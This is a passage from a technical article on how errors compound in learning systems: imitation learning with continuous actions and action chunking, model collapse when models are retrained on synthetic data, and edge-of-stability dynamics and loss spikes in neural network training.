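A chess move either matches the expert's or doesn't, but a motor command can be very close to the expert's without matching it, such as 0.731 instead of 0.732. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can approximate a smooth expert arbitrarily closely and still disagree with it at practically every step. The quadratic bound and the log-loss result don't help in that case, because both rely on making disagreements rare.

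With continuous actions, error growth depends on how the system responds to small deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues studied very stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. They considered "simple" learners, whose action depends smoothly on the current state alone, apart from random noise that is the same in every state. They constructed a family of tasks in which any method that produces a simple learner
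 does badly on at least one task. Over T steps of that task, the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the achievable training error, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. Changing the training method can't help, because the proof applies to the learned policy regardless of how it was trained.

The proof uses two systems that the recordings can't tell apart. Each has a state with two parts, x and y, and the learner controls both with commands u and v. At one setting of the construction, the first system is

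x(t+1) = 1.25x + 0.375y + u

y(t+1) = −0.375x + 0.5y + v

and the second is

x(t+1) = −0.9375x + 0.375y + u

y(t+1) = 0.5y + v

In the relevant recordings x is always zero, so they show only how the expert responds to y. That response, u = −0.375y, is correct in both systems. But the two experts respond differently to x, with the first using −1.25x and the second using +0.9375x.

A learner that has copied the response to y must still choose a response a·x to x. The loop gain for x is then 1.25 + a in the first system and a − 0.9375 in the second. Errors shrink in the first system only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in the second only if a is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges don't overlap, and even the best compromise gives gains of about 1.09 and −1.09, so errors grow in both systems.

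Without control, the first system is stable despite the 1.25, because y pushes x back towards zero. The expert's response to y cancels that push, which does no harm because the expert also controls x correctly. The learner copies the cancellation without having learned to control x.

For errors to compound, the learner must also make an initial error in x. If the expert were purely linear, the learner could copy it exactly along y and avoid that error. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half the runs in another region, where the expert follows a curve that the learner can only approximate. The mismatch moves x slightly away from zero, and the loop gain then amplifies this error.

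The simulation used a four-dimensional version with slightly weaker instability and 8,192 training recordings. During a single training run of ordinary behaviour cloning, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error in use rose. Sending random commands gave larger errors at first but over time outperformed every learned policy, because random commands don't interfere with the system's own stability. The simulated runs lasted at most 32 steps. The simulation confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in tasks not designed to be hard.

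### How learners can escape exponential growth

One way to limit compounding is action chunking, in which the learner observes the state, chooses several actions and carries them all out before observing again. Within a chunk it runs open loop, so a wrong response to the state can't feed back into the next action. If a system left alone shrinks a deviation by an eighth per step, eight steps remove about two thirds of it. In the simulation, executing chunks of several actions avoided exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the system is stable on its own, long enough chunks keep the error in use within a constant factor of the training error, whatever the horizon. This guarantee requires the learner to carry out the whole chunk, so it doesn't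 cover predicting eight actions and executing only the first.

Real tasks may not meet the stability condition. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors after they entered a chunked system and found that clearly stable states were uncommon. Where the growth rate could be determined from the measurements, errors often grew.

Chunking may also work for a different reason. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that single-step policies succeeded 69% of the time on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and chunked ones 89%. A policy that chose an action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, reached 94%. It made as many decisions as the single-step policy, so making fewer decisions can't explain the gain. Lazzati and colleagues argue that older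 states have accumulated less error and so look more like the recordings.

The proof covers systems in which a deviation in the state does not grow by itself, but the learner's reaction can add an error of the same size. A single-step learner's error can then double at every step, growing by a factor of 2^T over T steps. With chunks or a delay of k steps, the worst-case factor is (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10, this reduces the factor from about 10^30 to about 3 × 10^10, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee. Delay reduces the stability margin of a well-tuned controller, but it can help a learner whose reactions are wrong. It does not always help as much as chunking. On a difficult tool-hanging task, chunked policies succeeded 75% of the time, delayed ones 52% and single-step ones 28%.

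Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better than ordinary behaviour cloning in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues. Such a policy isn't "simple", since its randomness can differ from state to state. A one-dimensional example shows how such randomness could help. Suppose an error x becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u at each step, where u is the learner's action and the sign is fixed but unknown to the learner. If the learner tosses a coin at each step between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x, it has an even chance of removing the error, and otherwise multiplies its size by 2.2. After ten steps the error is gone in all but about one run in 1,024, though in that run it is about 2,700 times larger. Alternating between the two actions is safer, because one of the first two must be right. Lazzati and colleagues found little sign that the diffusion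 policies they trained choose between clearly different actions, so coin-tossing probably doesn't explain why these policies work on robots.

Better recordings remove the ambiguity. If the expert's states at every step vary smoothly in all directions, the recordings also show how the expert responds to x. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning then avoids exponential error growth. One way to get more varied states is to disturb the expert's actions while it works and record the actions it intended. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed recordings can be enough even if the system is unstable without the expert. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require the expert to look at the learner's mistakes.

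Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in an unstable system, without extra data of this kind, any method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings has a worst case in which the error grows at least as fast as 2^T. At that rate, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 in ten steps. The result holds even if the method uses memory, randomness or abrupt responses. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, so it doesn't rule out the alternating trick, which works in one dimension.

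### Growth rates and closeness to a limit

The results hold different things fixed as the horizon grows, so their growth rates are comparable only with that in mind:

| Conditions | Total error over T steps | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss, learner can represent the expert, shared parameters, capped total reward | no growth | number of recordings |
| The same, with reward at every step | at most in proportion to T | number of recordings |
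| DAgger, where the expert can repair mistakes quickly | at most in proportion to T | error per step on the learner's states |
| Executed chunks in a system stable on its own | at most in proportion to T | error per step on the recordings |
| Behaviour cloning, discrete actions, no recovery | at most T² | error per step on the recordings |
| Continuous actions, well-spread recordings | at most T² | error per step on the recordings |
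| Continuous actions, stable system, simple learner | at least 1.05^T in the worst case | number of recordings |
| Continuous actions, unstable system, ordinary recordings only | at least 2^T in the worst case | number of recordings |

Errors can compound only in the last four rows. These are all worst-case results, so they don't show how often a system comes near its worst case. For example, Foster and colleagues' simulated walking robot had continuous actions, but its relative shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

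Errors likewise either fade or grow when a model predicts the future by feeding its own predictions back in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the error after T steps as roughly εL^T/(L − 1), where ε is the error added at each step and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a deviation. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the error is about 138 after 100 steps. With the same ε and L = 0.9, the feedback recursion gives an upper limit of 0.01.

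None of these theorems includes distance from a performance limit as a variable. All else being equal, a smaller ε lowers every upper bound that contains it, so a better learner is safer. How fast errors grow depends on how the system and the learner respond to deviations, and on what the recordings contain.

Misspecification, where the learner's model can't represent the expert, comes closer to supporting the claim about limits. Even at the limit of its model, such a learner makes errors that more recordings can't remove, and the log-loss guarantee no longer holds in its simple form. But these errors come from the gap between learner and expert, which is absent when a learner reaches the limit of a model that can represent the expert.

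The simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues comes closer still, because the learner performed worse in use as it approached its lowest error on held-out recordings. In the two-system example, a more exact copy of the expert's response to y removes more of the push that kept x from growing, so improvement on the recordings can raise the loop gain. This depends on the recordings never showing x. If they did, the learner could match the expert just as closely and also learn the correct response to x, which would reduce the gain for x to zero.

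## How errors grow across generations of retraining in theory

A learner that copies an expert encounters the effects of its own errors within a single run. When developers train a new model on an older model's output, errors pass through the training data instead, and each feedback cycle takes a whole generation. The simplest example, which can be worked out exactly, is a normal distribution repeatedly refitted to samples drawn from the previous fit.

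### A Gaussian trained on its own samples

Suppose the real data follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The first model consists of the mean and variance of n real data points. It generates n new points, and the second model takes its mean and variance from those alone. Each later generation repeats this process with n points from the model before it.

The mean of n samples differs from the mean of their distribution by a random error whose expected square is σ²/n. The next generation starts from this wrong mean and adds its own error. Later generations don't use the real data, so nothing corrects the error, and its loop gain is exactly one. The errors from each generation are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the total expected squared error after T generations is Tσ²/n. With n = 100, the root-mean-square error reaches one standard deviation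 of the real data after 100 generations.

The variance tends to shrink over generations, even with the usual unbiased estimate, which divides by n − 1 and keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain when the two are multiplied (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). The average logarithm of the factor is about −1/(n − 1), or −0.0101 for n = 100, so the median variance halves in about 69 generations. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides by n, it halves in about 34.

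After 690 generations, the median variance is about a thousandth of σ². About 3% of runs still have a variance above σ², and a few of these variances are large enough to keep the average where it started. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that the average standard deviation also shrinks towards zero, in any number of dimensions. In the one-dimensional example, it halves in about 275 generations. The same process therefore shows no loss in the average variance, a slow loss in the average standard deviation and a fairly quick loss in the median variance.

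Drift of the mean and loss of variance are separate failures. Each would still occur if every generation used the true value of the other parameter. They interact, though, because the mean moves in smaller steps as the variance falls. In almost every run, the model ends up as a narrow distribution centered away from the true mean. Larger samples slow both failures. At n = 10,000, the median variance takes about 6,900 generations to halve, so a model closer to the true distribution is also more stable in this loop.

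Repeated retraining removes variety from categorical data as well as numerical data. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, analyse exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, the Poisson and the coin toss. In the coin example, a model with probability p of heads generates M tosses, and the next model sets p to the share of heads. The expected value of p doesn't change, but p itself fluctuates until some generation comes up all heads or all tails, and then it stays at 1 or 0. A model that starts at 70% heads ends at 100% with probability 0.7 and at 0% with probability 0.3, so the average over many runs is still about 70% even though every run ends at the wrong value.

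This is bias amplification without a systematic push, since chance alone turns a 70 to 30 split into 100 to 0 in most runs. The expected value of p(1 − p), which measures the remaining variety, falls by a fraction 1/M per generation, so it too halves in 69 generations when M is 100. In a model that stores a separate frequency for every possible item, an item missing from one generation's sample never comes back. Jangjoo and colleagues also find that, for a given sample size, models with more parameters lose variety faster.

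### Replacement and accumulation

Now suppose that the learner keeps all its old data and adds n new points per generation. At generation t, the newest batch makes up 1/t of the training set. It comes from a model whose mean equals the average of everything collected before, so it moves the overall average by only 1/t of its own random miss:

error(t) = error(t−1) + miss(t)/t

The expected square of each step is therefore σ²/n divided by t², and after T generations the expected squared error is

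(σ²/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

The sum in brackets approaches π²/6, about 1.645, and never exceeds it. The loop gain is still one, so accumulation doesn't correct earlier errors. Accumulation limits the total error only because the new errors shrink quickly enough.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this bound for a sequence of linear regressions in which each model provides the labels for the next. With d coefficients, N examples per round and label noise of variance σ², the first model's expected squared error is σ²d/(N − d − 1). Replacement multiplies this error by the number of generations, while accumulation multiplies it by the sum above. For d = 10, N = 111 and σ² = 1, the error starts at 0.1 and reaches 1.0 after ten generations with replacement, compared with 0.155 with accumulation.

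If the training set grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model, the error added at generation t shrinks as 1/t. The total error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, slowly but without limit.

| Generations | Replacement, fixed size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

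The table gives expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column shows why larger synthetic training sets only slowed the decline in the language-model experiment described earlier. Doubling the purely synthetic set every generation would stop the decline by keeping the total error below twice its first value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data recursive training needs in general.

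In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Apratim Dey and David Donoho extended the bound from linear regression to exponential families, including logistic regression. By their account, a model trained on accumulated data is at least as accurate as one trained once on 60% of the original real data. Their proof fixes the number of generations and lets the sample size grow without limit, so it doesn't cover a long series of models trained on modest samples.

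Accumulating data also means that each generation takes more compute to train than the last. Dey and Donoho simulated a variant that avoids this increase by training each model on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data. The error was higher than with full accumulation and seemed to level off, though they could not tell whether it was still growing slowly.

The bound limits the harm from retraining but does not guarantee any benefit. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, point out that when all new data are synthetic, a learner estimating a mean would do better to use only its first real batch. Its error in the table would then stay at 1.

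### Adding real data at every generation

Real data can bring the loop gain below one. Bertrand and colleagues consider a learner that reuses the same real data in every generation and adds λ synthetic points for each real one. They prove that a model that starts close enough to the best one in its family returns to it if

λ(1 + m) < 1/2

Here m measures mismatch, which grows with the distance between the real distribution and the best model in the family. The proof requires m < 1 and λ(1 + m) < 1/2. The loop gain is then at most λ(1 + m)/(1 − λ(1 + m)), which is below one. With no mismatch, the gain is at most 1/3 for λ = 0.25 and at most 2/3 for λ = 0.4. Without mismatch, λ must be below 1/2, and this limit falls towards 1/4 as m approaches 1. A model family closer to the real distribution therefore has a larger stability margin, which is the opposite of the claim that systems become less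 stable near their performance limits.

This condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. It isn't necessary for the mean of a Gaussian. The new mean is a weighted average of the real mean and the old model's mean, so the gain is λ/(1 + λ), which is always below one. The gain is 0.5 for equal amounts of real and synthetic data and 0.9 for nine synthetic points per real one.

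The theorem assumes unlimited samples. With a finite number, each generation adds a new sampling error, and Bertrand and colleagues show that the total error stays bounded in the way the feedback recursion predicts.

Amin and colleagues combine accumulation with a steady supply of new real data, which the learner can't distinguish from synthetic data. If a share p of each new batch is synthetic, the gain in round t is 1 − (1 − p)/t. The gain approaches one as data accumulate, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. If p is below one half, the squared error still falls in proportion to 1/t, as it would with real data alone, though it remains higher. If p is above one half, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/t^(2(1−p)). To halve the squared error, the number of rounds must double with only real data, quadruple at p = 0.75 and increase 32-fold at p = 0.9.

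Amin and colleagues show that a classification learner can stop improving once more than half of each new batch is synthetic, if it always picks the rule with the fewest errors on its accumulated data. This can happen even when the task is only to find a threshold on a line. They also construct algorithms that keep improving whatever the synthetic share, if computation is unlimited.

Jangjoo and colleagues show that a single outside data point in each generation can be enough to prevent collapse, by which they mean the loss of variety, however many synthetic points accompany it. One point among a million makes no difference in ordinary statistics, but in a loop it pulls the model slightly towards the truth in every generation, while the synthetic points have no preferred direction.

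But a model can keep its variety and still be far from the truth. In the Gaussian-mean example, with a known variance, M synthetic points and one new real point per generation, the gain is M/(M + 1) and each generation adds a squared error of about σ²/M. The long-run expected squared error is about σ²/2, whether M is a hundred or a million, because increasing M reduces the new error but brings the gain closer to one, and these effects cancel. This is the trade-off described in the first section. For a fair coin, the formula of Jangjoo and colleagues implies that the model's probability of heads keeps changing and, in the long run, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

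Regularization, which penalizes extreme parameter values, can also preserve variety, but not in every model. Jangjoo and colleagues find that in a Poisson model of counts, the mean still falls to zero under one common penalty. A small amount of outside data prevents this.

Applied to the same Gaussian mean, with 10,000 data points per generation, the different arrangements give the following expected squared errors, again as multiples of the first model's:

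| New data in each generation | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic, old data discarded | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| One real point, the rest synthetic, old data discarded | 10 | 906 | 5,000 |
| 1% real, the rest synthetic, old data discarded | 9.2 | 50 | 50 |
| All synthetic, old data kept | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.645 |

If collapse means that error grows without limit, the last three rows all avoid it. Yet their final errors differ by a factor of about 3,000, and one real point makes almost no difference for the first ten generations. A developer who retrains a model only a few times would learn little from the long-run column.

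### Strong model collapse

Mixing looks much worse in Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They prove that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They study linear regression with d coefficients and n examples, of which a share p carry labels from a rule that differs from the true one. Let c² be the average squared difference between the two rules' labels. If n is much larger than d, the fitted rule lands a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the synthetic one, and the test error is approximately

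σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduces the first term but not the second. The effect of a 1% synthetic share, with σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, depends on the size of the training set:

| Examples | Error from sampling | Error from synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The same contamination raises the smallest learner's error by one per cent, doubles the middle learner's and multiplies the largest learner's by about a hundred. Here a learner is more sensitive when it is closer to the limit set by the amount of data, but only in relative terms. The added error is the same in every row, and there is no feedback loop to make it grow.

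Dohmatob and colleagues' result is compatible with the π²/6 bound because the two rest on different assumptions about the source of the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the gap c² fixed as the training set grows, as if all the synthetic data came from an old, weak model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use synthetic data from models that were each trained on at least n examples. Those models become more accurate as n grows, so c² shrinks roughly as fast as the sampling error, and the error floor disappears. The studies also differ in what they measure, since Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether error keeps falling with more data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether it stays bounded over generations.

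When the gap is fixed, giving the synthetic data less weight helps, but this requires knowing which data are synthetic, and Dohmatob and colleagues find that the best weight approaches zero as the training set grows. In their simplified neural networks, poor synthetic data harms larger models more, as long as the models have fewer adjustable parameters than training examples. Beyond that point, adding parameters can reduce the damage.

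### When accumulation fails

Barzilai and Shamir extend the guarantee for accumulation to a broad class of models trained by maximum likelihood. The number of samples per generation has to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. The parameters then stay within a distance of the truth proportional to 1/√n, regardless of the number of generations. In their proof, each update is the newest batch's random error divided by the number of batches so far, plus a small correction. The squares of the main terms again add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ….

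Barzilai and Shamir's two most important conditions are that small changes in the parameters change the model's distribution smoothly, and that moving the parameters in any direction changes it noticeably. They think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The second condition seems doubtful for large networks, because many changes to their weights have almost no effect on the output.

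They also show what can go wrong without smoothness. In their example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a parameter a describes how far the model departs from that distribution. As a rises from zero, the model shifts a little probability to the range from 2 to 3. Half of the shifted probability goes into a spike, which can be anywhere in that range and becomes extremely narrow as a grows.

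The first model is very close to the truth, with its parameter *a* at about 1/(2n). It assigns a probability of about 1/(4n) to the range from 2 to 3, so there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of its n samples falls there. When that happens, the second model is fitted to data that include a point the real distribution could never have produced. The likelihood is highest when the model puts a very narrow spike on exactly that point, and a spike that narrow requires a large *a*. The second model therefore ends up far from the truth, even though half of its training data are real.

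In this example, the loop turns an error of size 1/n into one of fixed size, a gain of order n. The example uses a different family of distributions for each n, but Barzilai and Shamir also build a single family that collapses at every sample size, after a number of generations that can grow as slowly as log log n. They call these constructions artificial and doubt that a smooth family could behave this way.

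### Models that learn from one another

So far each model has learned only from its own predecessors. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) consider networks in which any model can train on the output of any other. They say a model collapses if its error grows without limit compared with the error it would have from the same amount of real data. They call a source stable if it never changes, whether it is a supply of real data or a frozen model trained on real data.

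Wu and colleagues prove for linear regression, and for a broad class of estimators in the limit of large samples, that the pattern of connections determines which models collapse. A model that keeps learning collapses if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models. It also collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from a model cut off in this way. The result requires that every connection supply at least some fixed share of the receiving model's data and that the amount of data per round not grow too quickly.

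In one of their examples, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. The fourth eventually collapses no matter how large its share of real data is, as long as the share from the other model stays fixed. For a rough idea of the speed, suppose that a model cut off from real data supplies 10% of another model's data. In the Gaussian case, drift adds σ²/n to the cut-off model's expected squared error each generation, and about 1% of this reaches the other model. After 100 generations, the inherited error is about as large as the error of a model trained once on n real points. The collapse that the theorem guarantees can therefore be slow.

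Adding one connection between models can make all of them collapse. In another example, one frozen model supplies training data to four others, and none of them collapses. If the frozen model starts to learn from one of the four, all five collapse, including one that also receives real data.

### Diffusion models

The errors so far came from limited samples or a poor source. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that a retraining loop can drift even if every model learns its training data perfectly. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The last part is numerically unstable, so in practice the sampler stops a short time t₀ before the end and leaves a little noise in the output. If the output becomes training data, the next model reproduces that noise and adds its own.

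Suppose a share r of each generation's data is new and real, and the rest comes from the previous model. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the series approaches a limit, which is a mixture of blurred copies of the real distribution. A share r of the limit has gone through one round of blurring, r(1 − r) through two, r(1 − r)² through three, and so on. If each round adds t₀ of blurring, the average is t₀/r. This is the formula b/(1 − g) again, with a fresh error b = t₀ and a gain g = 1 − r. With t₀ = 0.01, the average is 0.1 if 10% of the data are real and 1.0 if 1% are.

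These amounts visibly change a distribution with two peaks, at −0.95 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. At t₀ = 0.01, the peaks merge into one after 60 rounds of blurring. About 0.2% of the limiting output has gone through that many rounds with 10% real data, compared with 55% with 1% real data.

Each generation multiplies the distance to the limit by at most √(1 − r)·e^(−t₀/2), so for r = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.01 the distance halves within about 12 generations. Stopping earlier, with a larger t₀, makes this factor smaller, so the loop settles faster but on a more blurred distribution. A factor below one means that the loop settles, but not that it settles on a good distribution.

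The damage also differs from the Gaussian example, where the model lost its spread. Here the model first gains noise and loses fine detail, and with no real data it would end up producing pure noise. Khelifa and colleagues prove that reducing t₀ towards zero over the generations removes the compounding in the long run if the models learn and sample without other errors. With such errors, the series stays within some distance of its ideal limit. Reducing t₀ also has a drawback, because the model's noise estimates are least reliable in the final steps.

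## Neural network training at its largest stable step size

Feedback also operates within a single training run, because the network's current errors determine the next change to its weights, which in turn affects its next errors. Developers prefer large steps because training then needs fewer of them, but steps above a certain size make the errors grow. Researchers can therefore use training to directly test a learning system at a stability limit.

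Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Gradient descent, the basic method, moves the weights downhill by the step size η times the slope of the loss. Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope steepens. The slope at x is λx, so

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηλ·x(t) = (1 − ηλ)·x(t)

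This is the rule for the simple controller without delay, with k = ηλ, so errors die out only if η is below 2/λ. For λ = 10 the limit is 0.2:

| Step size η | Loop gain | Error after 1 step | After 2 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 2.59 | 117 |

With a single direction, the best step size again has a gain margin of 2. But a network has a very large number of directions with different curvatures, and plain gradient descent uses one step size for all of them, so the fastest step size can be almost at the stability limit. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10 and another has a curvature of 0.1. At η = 0.1, the error in the second direction shrinks by only 1% per step. The step size that makes the slower of the two errors shrink as fast as possible is 2/(10 + 0.1), or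 about 0.198. This nearly doubles the speed in the flat direction but reduces the gain margin to 1.01.

### The edge of stability

The largest curvature in any direction, or sharpness, sets the limit for the whole network. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness during full-batch training, which computes each step from all the training examples. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose through almost all of training. With η = 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time.

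About 215 steps later the loss jumped. It soon began falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. On a truly quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in other fully connected and convolutional networks, in a Transformer (the usual architecture for language models) trained on text, and in standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. In another experiment they cut the step size partway through training, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness started rising at once and stopped near 300, so the larger step size had been keeping it from rising further.

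They couldn't explain why sharpness rises in the first place. It rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

Training can be very slow when the step size is kept small enough to avoid the stability limit. In a VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness would climb from 6.3 to about 2,228 if the steps were infinitesimally small. To stay stable throughout, the step size would have to be below 0.0009, and the network would need at least 16,622 steps to classify 99% of its training images correctly. The same network trained near the limit, with a step size of η = 0.16, reached that accuracy in 329 steps, about a fiftieth as many.

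### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* why the swings stop growing. When the weights bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss, being a distance x from the valley floor adds about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. Because x² is positive on both sides of the valley, lowering S reduces this added loss on either side. Gradient descent therefore drifts towards wider parts of the valley, where S is lower, and larger swings make the drift stronger.

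If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the simplified equations are

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy)·x(t)

y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η·(α − βx(t)²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the strength of the restoring force. With η = 0.01 and y = 5, the swings grow by 5% per step, or tenfold in about 47 steps. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. When y drops below zero, the swings shrink, and the cycle can begin again. The oscillation raises the loss by about x²/η, but the large step size lets the network keep learning quickly in other directions.

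In the adaptive controller that Rohrs and his colleagues studied, the square of a small oscillation also drove a slow drift, but that drift raised the feedback gain until the loop failed. In gradient descent, the drift lowers the curvature, which limits the instability.

Damian and colleagues' equations closely predicted the loss and sharpness of three small networks. Their proof covers a limited number of steps and assumes full-batch training, a sharpness that would otherwise keep rising, and only one unstable direction. When several directions became unstable at once, training looked much more chaotic. The restoring force may act too slowly if the first steps are far too large, which could explain why developers usually start with small steps and increase them gradually.

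Most developers compute each step from a small random batch of examples, which changes the limit. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the curvature of each batch's loss along its own slope settles near 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss stays lower. The limit also depends on the optimizer, the method of turning slopes into steps. In *The Road Taken* (2026), a network trained with the AdaGrad optimizer settled at 1.4 times the predicted limit at one step size and at 21 times the predicted limit when the step size was ten times larger. The 2/λ rule is exact for gradient descent on quadratic losses, but other optimizers need their own versions of it.

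Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in language models in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). They tried longer and longer steps in the direction of the next update until the loss rose, which usually took five or six loss evaluations. Dividing that step size by the one in use gives a rough gain margin for the next step. In small language models trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, curvature rose to the limit for that optimizer and stayed there while the step size was constant. In OLMo-2, with seven billion parameters, curvature rose through most of training. But the step size kept falling during that run, which raised the limit too, so the rise alone doesn't show that curvature had reached the limit.

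### Loss spikes

Some training runs have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. A spike may disappear within a few steps or become a divergence from which the run never recovers.

Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared slopes. As the slopes shrink during successful training, the average shrinks too, and the effective steps get longer. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that this can push Adam past its stability limit even on the loss ½x², whose curvature is constant. The slopes then grow, but the average responds too slowly to shorten the steps in time. In one run, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782, and the average did not start to rise until step 845. When the average responded faster, Adam only oscillated around the limit.

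A setting called β₂ controls how quickly old slopes lose influence on the average. At 0.999 a slope loses half its influence in about 690 steps, and at 0.95 in about 14. Lower values led to fewer spikes in a language model with 187 million parameters. Bai and colleagues proved their account only for the one-dimensional quadratic, and they expect changes in the loss surface to contribute to spikes in large models.

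*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies "time-bomb" spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss doesn't prevent the average score from drifting, and Adam causes it to drift. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but the 16-bit format common in training represents numbers near 1 in steps of about 0.008 and numbers near 100 in steps of 0.5. Scores of 100.0 and 100.2 therefore both round to 100, and the two tokens get the same probability.

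To test this, Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the final layer in models with 28 million parameters. Runs with the lowest precision failed first, runs with the usual mixed precision failed later, and runs with 32-bit precision stayed stable with all five random seeds. Penalizing large scores, re-centering them or changing the final layer's optimizer also prevented failure. The models were small and the step sizes were deliberately high, so the results may not carry over to ordinary large runs. However, *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on training a large model, attributes most of that model's spikes to low numerical precision and extreme internal values.

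Closeness to a limit does not by itself predict the outcome. Cohen and colleagues' networks trained productively at the limit because growing oscillations soon lowered the loop gain. In Bai and colleagues' runs a similar correction came late, and in the time-bomb runs nothing in the loss opposed the drift.

### Spikes in large runs

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives unusually detailed training records for a family of language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The developers counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. During the main training of the largest model, they went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, not counting restarts from the latest one. Spikes occurred even with a β₂ of 0.95, so a fast average does not eliminate them.

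In one episode the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The developers resumed from a copy saved shortly before the jump, and five of the six attempts that reached the same point spiked there again. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that set off short spikes only postponed the next ones. The data can't be the whole explanation in *K2-Horizon* either, because the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same batches in the same order. The smaller model, which used twice the step size, had 509 spikes, while the larger had 105.

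The timing of spikes is consistent with step size playing a role. In the runs that held step size constant after an initial increase, 43% to 67% of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the smallest model's run, which gradually reduced it, 91% did. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of spikes came early for a predecessor that also reduced its step size. These runs differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step-size schedule.

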